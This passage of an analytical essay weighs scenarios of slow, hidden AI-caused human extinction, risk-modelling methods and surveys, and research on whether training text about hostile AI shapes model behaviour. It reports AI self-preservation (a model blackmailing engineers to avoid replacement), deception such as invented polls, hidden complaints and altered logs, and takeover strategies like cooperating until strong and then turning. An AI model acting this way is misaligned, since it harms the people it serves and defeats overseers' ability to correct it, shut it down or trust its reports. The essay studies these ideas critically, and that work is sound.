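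A very rough guess from 2018 was that about 100 teams were trying to build general AI and would succeed at evenly spaced times over two years, so a new competitor would appear about every seven days. Even if the gap were a year, a plan lasting 30 years would have to survive the arrival of about 30 rivals.

An AI in that position would have little time to look for the most elegant plan, so Turchin and Denkenberger think it would probably choose "simpler and more brutal routes". They expect an AI that wanted paperclips and one that wanted to help people to behave almost identically at this stage, since both would first have to survive, although the helpful one might try to do less harm. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a hunted AI would begin a programme lasting generations. It doesn't show that crude methods would succeed, and people would notice them immediately.

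Other AIs might also report the plan. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that a model trained to earn rewards on its current task would have a reason to tell people about another AI's takeover plan if that earned it more reward. To avoid this, the hidden AI would have to deceive the other systems, unless they all wanted the same outcome.

Developers also replace their models often, and the replacement might not share the old model's goals. Bostrom suggests that an AI might accept being switched off if it expected its makers to give its successor a similar goal. This would help a long plan survive, but each new model would need a goal close enough to the old one to continue the plan, and would have to keep it secret. OpenAI took days or weeks to trace the 2026 intrusions by its agents, so a plan lasting decades would need much more luck to stay hidden.

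Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage over one that escapes, because it doesn't have to spend resources on hiding and fighting. It could keep cooperating until it was superintelligent and controlled a large infrastructure, and then turn on them. Until then it would only have to hide its intentions, since its owners would have approved its actions. An AI that was secretly making people infertile would lose this advantage.

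### The need for human workers

As RAND's researchers observed, an AI that cannot run without people would probably shut itself down by killing them. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect people to be useful to an AI until it has technology to replace them. Killing people slowly would remove the electricians and engineers the AI depended on, and fear or grief might disrupt the survivors' work.

If infertility stopped all births, the workforce would not shrink as a result for nearly 20 years, which might be long enough to build robots to replace human workers. This is the strongest practical argument for a slow route, but an AI that expected to have those robots in 20 years could wait for them. Preventing births in the meantime would bring it little benefit and would alarm everyone.

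### How narrow the conditions are

Once an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to take over the world against all opposition, it no longer needs to hide. As the Existential Risk Observatory's commenter said, it would not need to hurry either, so it could choose a slow method or a fast one.

| The AI's position | What would usually serve it best | Why |
|---|---|---|
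| Much weaker than humanity but gaining power | Cooperating and harming nobody | Deaths would prompt an investigation it could not survive |
| Weaker than humanity and about to lose its chance | Acting quickly, or giving up | A slow plan would not finish in time |
| Strong enough to take over | Taking control | Further delay gives rivals time to catch up |
| Already in control | Acting at whatever speed suits its goal | Nobody can stop it |

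Slow, hidden killing is not the best choice in any of these positions. It would be the best choice only if the AI wanted people dead, not merely powerless, and could harm nearly everyone on Earth but could not take control. The AI would also have to expect to remain undiscovered and without rivals for decades or centuries, and be able to manage without people by the end.

The second and third conditions are very hard to meet together. To mislead every independent laboratory and statistics office for decades, an AI would need enormous influence over governments and science, and with that much influence it would already be close to controlling the world.

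A lasting stalemate is the most plausible exception. An AI might gain great influence but be unable to take over openly because nuclear-armed states could still destroy its data centres. If it did not expect to become any stronger, a shrinking human population might slowly tip the balance in its favour. But the stalemate would have to last for generations while people failed to build a better AI of their own. The AI would also have to judge that a secret attack was less likely to provoke a war than an open one, although people who discovered a secret attack might retaliate just as fiercely.

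The choice would also depend on the AI's goals, because only an AI with an extremely long-term goal would have a reason to begin a plan that took centuries. *Scheming AIs* contrasts a model whose goal is as many paperclips as possible across all of time and space with one whose goal is three to five paperclips by five o'clock. The second could almost fully achieve its goal without seizing anything.

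### Why it would want people dead

An AI that takes over may have no particular wish to kill anyone. In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. Both figures assume that a takeover happens, so they are not estimates of the overall risk from AI. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

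He considers three reasons why people might die.

| Reason | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industry destroys the conditions people need | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| The AI wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
| Killing people helps the AI take or keep power | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people on average, on the same condition |

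The largest risk comes from indifference. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an all-powerful AI with no motive to keep people alive would let its industry kill them. But he thinks even a very weak motive could prevent this, because sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion into space by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

He puts the chance that an AI would have at least such a weak motive at about 85%. It might care slightly about people, or expect others who do, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for sparing them. He gives a 20% chance that the motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AI was impatient or racing against other AIs. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70% (0.85 × 0.8).

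A commenter on Redwood Research's post accepted the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10% to 15%, arguing that developers who managed to teach an AI genuine concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. On those figures, a takeover would usually cause extinction. Others object that a billionth of the AI's resources might be a whole galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a slight preference. But Greenblatt uses "weak motive" to mean one strong enough to make an AI give up that share, whatever its absolute size. Nobody has data that could settle which kind of motive an AI would have. A reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* is closer to Greenblatt's view, putting the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, rather than 99%.

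An AI that cared only a little about people might not preserve their way of life. It might keep some of them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Its concern would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when killing people could improve its chances of winning. Greenblatt expects a less capable AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would have more trouble securing power otherwise. He also notes that sparing people could help the AI keep human allies for a time.

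None of his three reasons gives the AI much cause to kill slowly and secretly. Deaths during a takeover would be fast, and deaths from industry would come after the AI had taken control. An AI that simply wanted people dead would also be safer waiting until then.

Mild concern for people could explain a slow extinction better than hatred. An AI that wanted the Earth but didn't want to hurt anyone alive might let people live out their lives but prevent new births, leaving nobody after about a century. It might keep this secret to spare them distress. But if Greenblatt is right about the resources required, the AI could keep a human population alive indefinitely and give up almost nothing.

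His estimate excludes some slow outcomes by definition. He counts an extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, so a four-century decline at a fertility rate of 0.7 would not qualify. He also excludes cases in which people knowingly decide to stop existing when they could have continued, but not cases in which an AI deceived them into that decision.

### A benevolent AI that wants no more births

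Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an AI that would want humanity to end for humanity's own good. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad for people and that nobody should have children. Metzinger, a German philosopher, asks readers to suppose that a superintelligent AI fully respects human interests and reasons better than people do about ethics. It reaches an anti-natalist conclusion in several steps:

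- People want to increase happiness, and the AI accepts this as one of their highest values.
- It finds that conscious creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experiences.
- It also finds that relieving suffering is more urgent than adding happiness, and concludes that people's values, made consistent, put less suffering first.
- Nobody can suffer from not existing, so it would be best for future people never to be born.

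People can't see this, the AI believes, because evolution has given them an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to stay alive.

Metzinger says the scenario is not a prediction, and he gives it no probability. He also points out that the AI's claim about the balance of experience might be false. Most survey respondents describe themselves as fairly happy. The AI would attribute those answers to existence bias, but then nothing people say about their own lives could count against its claim, which makes the claim very hard to test.

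Even if the claim were true, ending humanity might not be the best remedy. Metzinger suggests that the AI could instead help people change their brains so that life became worth living. He adds that wild animals would still suffer if every human were content. Human extinction alone would not end their suffering either, so it would not achieve the aim of an AI that cared about all conscious creatures.

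The route Metzinger imagines is slow but open. Anti-natalists generally oppose killing people who already exist, and in his scenario the AI gently presents its findings and tries to persuade people. He expects people to declare war on it immediately. An AI that foresaw this might decide to prevent births in secret, though Metzinger doesn't suggest this.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an AI that does this on a much smaller scale. It helps plan a city and decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It knows most people would dislike the plan but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it invents favourable polls and hides complaints. An AI that secretly sterilised people for their own good would be deceiving them for the same reason. Unlike Metzinger's AI, it could not fully respect their interests, and its makers would call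 it misaligned.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor argues that the outcome would depend on what the AI's developers meant by ethics. If the AI learned people's values from the choices they make, it would never conclude that they were biased towards existing. It might conclude this if it tried to work out what better-informed people would want, but there are many ways to do that and they can give different answers. Gloor also objects that Metzinger considers only how life feels and ignores people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. For example, a parent may accept years of worry and lost sleep to raise a child.

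Developers could therefore decide in advance that no argument for ending humanity would count, but they would risk building their own moral mistakes into the AI. That decision would also be hard to carry out. Teaching an AI ethics by example avoids having to define ethics, but Gloor points out that somebody still has to choose and label the examples, and different choices could produce an AI with different values.

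## How researchers judge the plausibility of such scenarios

Greenblatt's figures for deaths after an AI takeover are guesses, as are most of the probabilities people give for AI catastrophes. Humans have never gone extinct, so researchers can't estimate the risk from past cases, as engineers can with plane crashes. They have to break a scenario into parts and examine each one, or ask well-informed people for their judgement.

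### Lists, trees and chains of events

Turchin and Denkenberger wanted their taxonomy to be as complete as possible because people can't compare hypotheses they haven't listed. They also argue that AI could fail in so many ways that some of the most serious failures are probably still missing. They may be right, but the length of a list is a poor guide to the total risk. Anyone could turn one scenario into five by naming five products that might cause it, without changing the risk.

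A fault tree shows how a particular disaster could happen. Engineers put the disaster at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. They connect these events with AND gates, where every event must happen, or OR gates, where any one is enough. If engineers know how often each part fails, they can calculate the probability of the disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety.

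Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligent AI.
- Somebody builds the AI that starts the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
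- Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to these conditions because they considered many of them highly uncertain. The tree still shows where people could intervene. For example, reliable containment would prevent the catastrophe whatever the AI's goals were. But the tree leaves out Critch's production web, in which no single AI seizes power, so a low probability at the top of the tree would not mean a low probability of extinction.

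*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* instead works forwards, tracing six risks from a hazard through an event to a harm and pairing each with a historical comparison. It compares a sudden loss of control to the 1973 military coup in Chile, and a gradual loss to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares before prices recovered within half an hour. These events show that an armed group can take power quickly and that automated systems can interact badly, but neither came close to ending a population.

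The paper describes one scenario per risk and doesn't estimate probabilities. A chain of events with no obvious gap is worth examining, but its author may have overlooked one. RAND used a stricter test by looking for an extinction scenario that survives expert scrutiny.

Some researchers want to use Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each event depends on others. They can update the network after a new experiment or incident, but the probabilities are hard to estimate. If an event depends on five others that each either happen or don't, researchers have to estimate its probability for each of the 32 combinations. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that specialists struggle to give well-calibrated estimates and that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI might fail, either,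 as engineers can for a reactor. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a scenario needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. The chance of all five happening is 0.5 to the power of 5, or about 3%. An argument that needs every step to hold is called conjunctive. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, ranging from 40% to 95%, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

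Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the wrong answer if the steps are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI comes to run most governments. If it does, each of the five steps has a 90% chance; if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 30% (0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵), compared with about 3% if the steps were independent. Dependence can also lower the chance of all five. If the first step has a 50% chance but makes people more cautious, so that each later step has only a 30% chance, the chance of all five falls to 0.4%.

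A disjunctive argument holds if at least one of several routes works. Ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance, give about a 26% chance that at least one succeeds. That chance is much lower if the routes share most of their steps.

| Assumption | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| One route with five independent steps | 3% |
| One route whose steps have a common cause | 30% |
| One route whose steps put people on their guard | 0.4% |
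| Ten independent routes with five steps each | 27% |
| Ten routes that differ only in their fifth step | 6% |

Real forecasters make this kind of mistake. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplied these to get about a 2% chance of winning it. Trump won the nomination, and although one result can't prove a forecast wrong, the stages were clearly not independent, since a candidate who survived the first few was probably stronger than he had looked.

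Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argues that people can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and multiplying their probabilities. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". The same method can also make disaster look likely. If humanity's survival required five independent safeguards to all work, and each had a 50% chance of working, the chance of disaster would be about 97%.

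All the pathways to an unnoticed extinction share several steps. The harm must reach nearly everyone, any survivors must fail to recover, and people must not understand what is happening until it is too late. Adding another suspicious product or form of persuasion to the list of pathways therefore raises the total risk very little. How the steps depend on one another matters more. An AI that already controlled the world would find almost every later step easier, while a weaker AI that was secretly killing people would face more investigators with every death. The same steps could therefore be fairly likely in the first case and extremely unlikely in the second.

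### What surveys and forecasts measure

Surveys avoid this arithmetic by asking people for an overall probability. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts randomly assigned AI researchers different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer to each of the three versions was 5% or 10%, according to the project's *FAQ*. A February 2026 survey of 59 people who lead or advise organisations working on AI safety and existential risk found a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who choose to work on a danger tend to think it is large, so these answers may not represent the views of AI researchers in general.

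*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey from May and June 2026 about disasters much smaller than human extinction. The respondents included "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In a 2022 tournament, the institute had asked other experts and superforecasters about extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

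| Who answered | What they were asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| People working on AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
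| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same event | 70% |

The superforecasters' estimate was higher than the experts' for a serious accident but about eight times lower for extinction. The comparison is rough because the two surveys were four years apart and involved different people, but it suggests that someone can expect AI to cause great harm without expecting it to kill all 8.2 billion people, which would take an event about 160 million times deadlier than one that kills 50.

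None of these surveys included a question about infertility, mass suicide, a falling birth rate or any other slow pathway. A researcher who answered 10% might have been thinking of a war, an engineered disease, or a future in which everyone is alive but powerless. Estimating the chance of an unnoticed extinction from that answer would require knowing how much of the 10% is extinction and how much of that would go unnoticed. Nobody has measured either share, but if they were a half and 1 in 50, the chance would be 0.1%.

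The answers are also less precise than they look. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, cite a 2008 survey that put the risk of human extinction this century at 19%, and call such precision meaningless. They prefer ranges whose upper bound is 100 times the lower bound. They argue that governments often don't need more precision, because a government would prepare for an asteroid in much the same way whether the chance of impact was 5% or 25%.

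Even their broad ranges may be too narrow for some risks. They suggest assuming that any catastrophe that kills a billion people has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction. But they also quote a climate scientist who put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would kill everyone at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower than 1%.

### Whether detail makes a scenario more credible

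A detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, though every added detail is another thing that could fail to happen. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario included the same break in relations.

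AI researchers may have made the same mistake in 2023. Their median estimate was 10% for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, but 5% for the broader question, which included that possibility. Different people answered the two questions, and most gave round numbers, so the difference could be partly an accident. It is still a good reason to be wary of vivid scenarios such as poisoned toothpaste or hypnotic chatbots.

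People who take AI risk seriously reply that the lack of a detailed scenario doesn't mean we are safe. An amateur playing chess against the best computer program can be sure of losing but can't name the winning move, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. They argue that, likewise, no human could specify the exact method a superintelligent AI would use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* observes that arguments for a sudden takeover usually leave out the physical route and present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence.

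The chess comparison is persuasive about an AI's skill but less persuasive about what that skill could achieve. Chess programs have beaten people in thousands of games, but both sides started with equal pieces. A competent amateur would never lose to a program that started with only its king. The argument also has to show that a winning move against all of humanity exists. Intelligence can't add oxygen-burning fuel to the Earth's crust or make a pesticide affect everybody equally, though it might find a method that avoids both limits.

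The chess comparison also doesn't support any particular pathway. If people can't predict what a superior opponent would do, they have little reason to expect it to cause infertility rather than use a method nobody has imagined. Accepting the argument is therefore a reason to worry more about AI in general but to be more sceptical of each named method.

Detail in a scenario is most useful for finding mistakes. Critch's claim that machines might use up the oxygen is specific enough to check against the size of the atmosphere, and it fails that check. The same check could not have ruled out a vaguer claim that machines might make the world uninhabitable, even though that claim would be no better supported.

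### Scenarios that leave no trace

The strongest objection to the idea of an unnoticed extinction is that no evidence could refute it. If a plot left no trace, its believers would expect to see normal birth rates and AI systems that appear honest. But we would expect to see the same things if there were no plot, so they can't support the idea either. Even after 50 years of observation, believers would have no better grounds for it than on the first day.

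Turchin and Denkenberger's communication scale raises a related problem. If probability means how often something happens in repeated trials, no observation can contradict a probability for an event that can happen only once. Most forecasters avoid this by treating a probability as a degree of confidence, which they can revise as they get new evidence, but a perfectly hidden plot would leave them no evidence to use.

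The best reply is that people can observe the conditions the plot needs. Barrett and Baum intended their model partly to show which earlier events people should monitor. Most of the slow pathways would need several of the following conditions.

| Condition | What people could examine | The position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can keep themselves running without people | Staffing and repairs at power stations, mines and chip factories | People still do essential work at all of them |
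| AI systems pursue unwanted goals and conceal them | Test results and records of what the systems did | OpenAI's agents have broken rules and altered logs, but have not shown a plan against humanity |
| Nobody can switch harmful systems off | Whether developers and governments can shut a system down when they need to | OpenAI shut down the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face |
| No independent laboratories or statistics offices remain | How many could work without one company's AI | Many could |
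| The harm reaches isolated groups | Births and health in communities with different diets and habits | Some of these groups, such as the Amish, are growing quickly |

Failing to find a condition that a scenario requires makes the scenario less plausible, however well the AI hides its intentions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that machines could already run the world's power stations alone, and that a thorough inspection would reveal this ability 80% of the time if it existed. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2% (0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9)).

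The scenario becomes less likely if it requires the AI to hide the robots too, because the AI must then also conceal the mines, factories and deliveries that so many robots would need. Adding assumptions like this can protect the theory from refutation, but each one makes the theory less probable because it is another condition that must hold.

Finding one of these conditions would not prove that the scenario was under way. Machines that could maintain themselves would remove one protection against extinction, but they could also benefit people, for example by making electricity cheaper. A falling birth rate would be even weaker evidence, because it has many other possible causes. The conditions are most useful as warnings, because people can act on them before anybody has been harmed.

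### Whether to publish lists of scenarios

Turchin and Denkenberger left some attacks out of their catalogue to avoid creating an information hazard. Bostrom introduced this term in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. The omissions are in their section on narrow AI, the kind that terrorists would be most likely to have soon.

This conflicts with their aim of listing every plausible hypothesis, and other researchers can't check what they left out. But researchers can catalogue a type of harm without explaining how to cause it. Public health officials can watch for unexplained infertility without knowing which compound a malicious person might choose. Secrecy can also do harm, as the case of the Californian pesticide workers showed. Jackson and colleagues recommend "tiered disclosure" for models of AI risk, which could let vetted specialists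 see details withheld from the public.

A newer concern among AI developers comes from the text used to train language models, which includes novels and research papers about hostile AI. A model trained on many such texts might learn to predict that an AI will be hostile, and then act that way itself. In 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment". The same year, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model on documents that merely discussed cheating by AI could make it cheat more, though later training removed the worst of the behaviour.

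In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training small models from scratch on different texts. They then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful or deceptive.

| Training text | Bad choices, questions related to the added documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
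| The same, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Internet text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |

Stories of bad behaviour had a small effect on the models' answers to questions like those in the stories and none on their answers to other questions. Stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral articles as well as hostile ones, so we can't tell from this result how much harm the hostile ones did. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the one trained with extra stories of bad behaviour made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

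A commenter on the forum post about *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the test questions and the added documents. The models were also far less capable than commercial ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) addresses both points. OpenAI trained a larger model on some of the same documents and then trained it to reason. The documents affected its answers to similar questions, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic conversations and tasks, models trained on documents about bad AI behaved about as well as those trained on documents about good AI.

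Anthropic's researchers put more blame on stories. In up to 96% of trials set at a fictional company, the Claude Opus 4 model blackmailed engineers to avoid being replaced. Anthropic traced this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to a post quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company considered science fiction the most likely source.

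The published experiments support a weaker claim. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes evidence that the behaviour came mainly from the model's initial training on text and that later training had failed to remove it. This evidence does not separate the effect of science fiction from that of other text, such as accounts of people blackmailing one another. In one experiment, training on documents about the company's principles and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that training text can improve a model's behaviour, but not that hostile stories caused the problem.

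Later training can also undo what a model has learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model to follow a set of rules when assigning trading ships, even if breaking them would make more money. The model followed the rules 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of its 8,192 later training examples to favour profit, it followed the rules 13% of the time, though it still endorsed them in conversation. The researchers didn't test stories about hostile AI, but the result suggests that such stories might also be easy to override, and that developers can't rely on stories about friendly AI.

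A single catalogue of extinction scenarios is unlikely to make AI systems noticeably worse. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) about misbehaving AI to a model's training text, roughly 80,000 books of 50,000 words each. This raised the model's rate of bad choices by six percentage points on one set of questions. The case for leaving out methods of attack is much stronger, because one reader with the right skills might be able to do harm. Developers still worried about their models could remove such catalogues from the training text. In the experiment, however, adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples described an AI that considered doing harm and decided against it.
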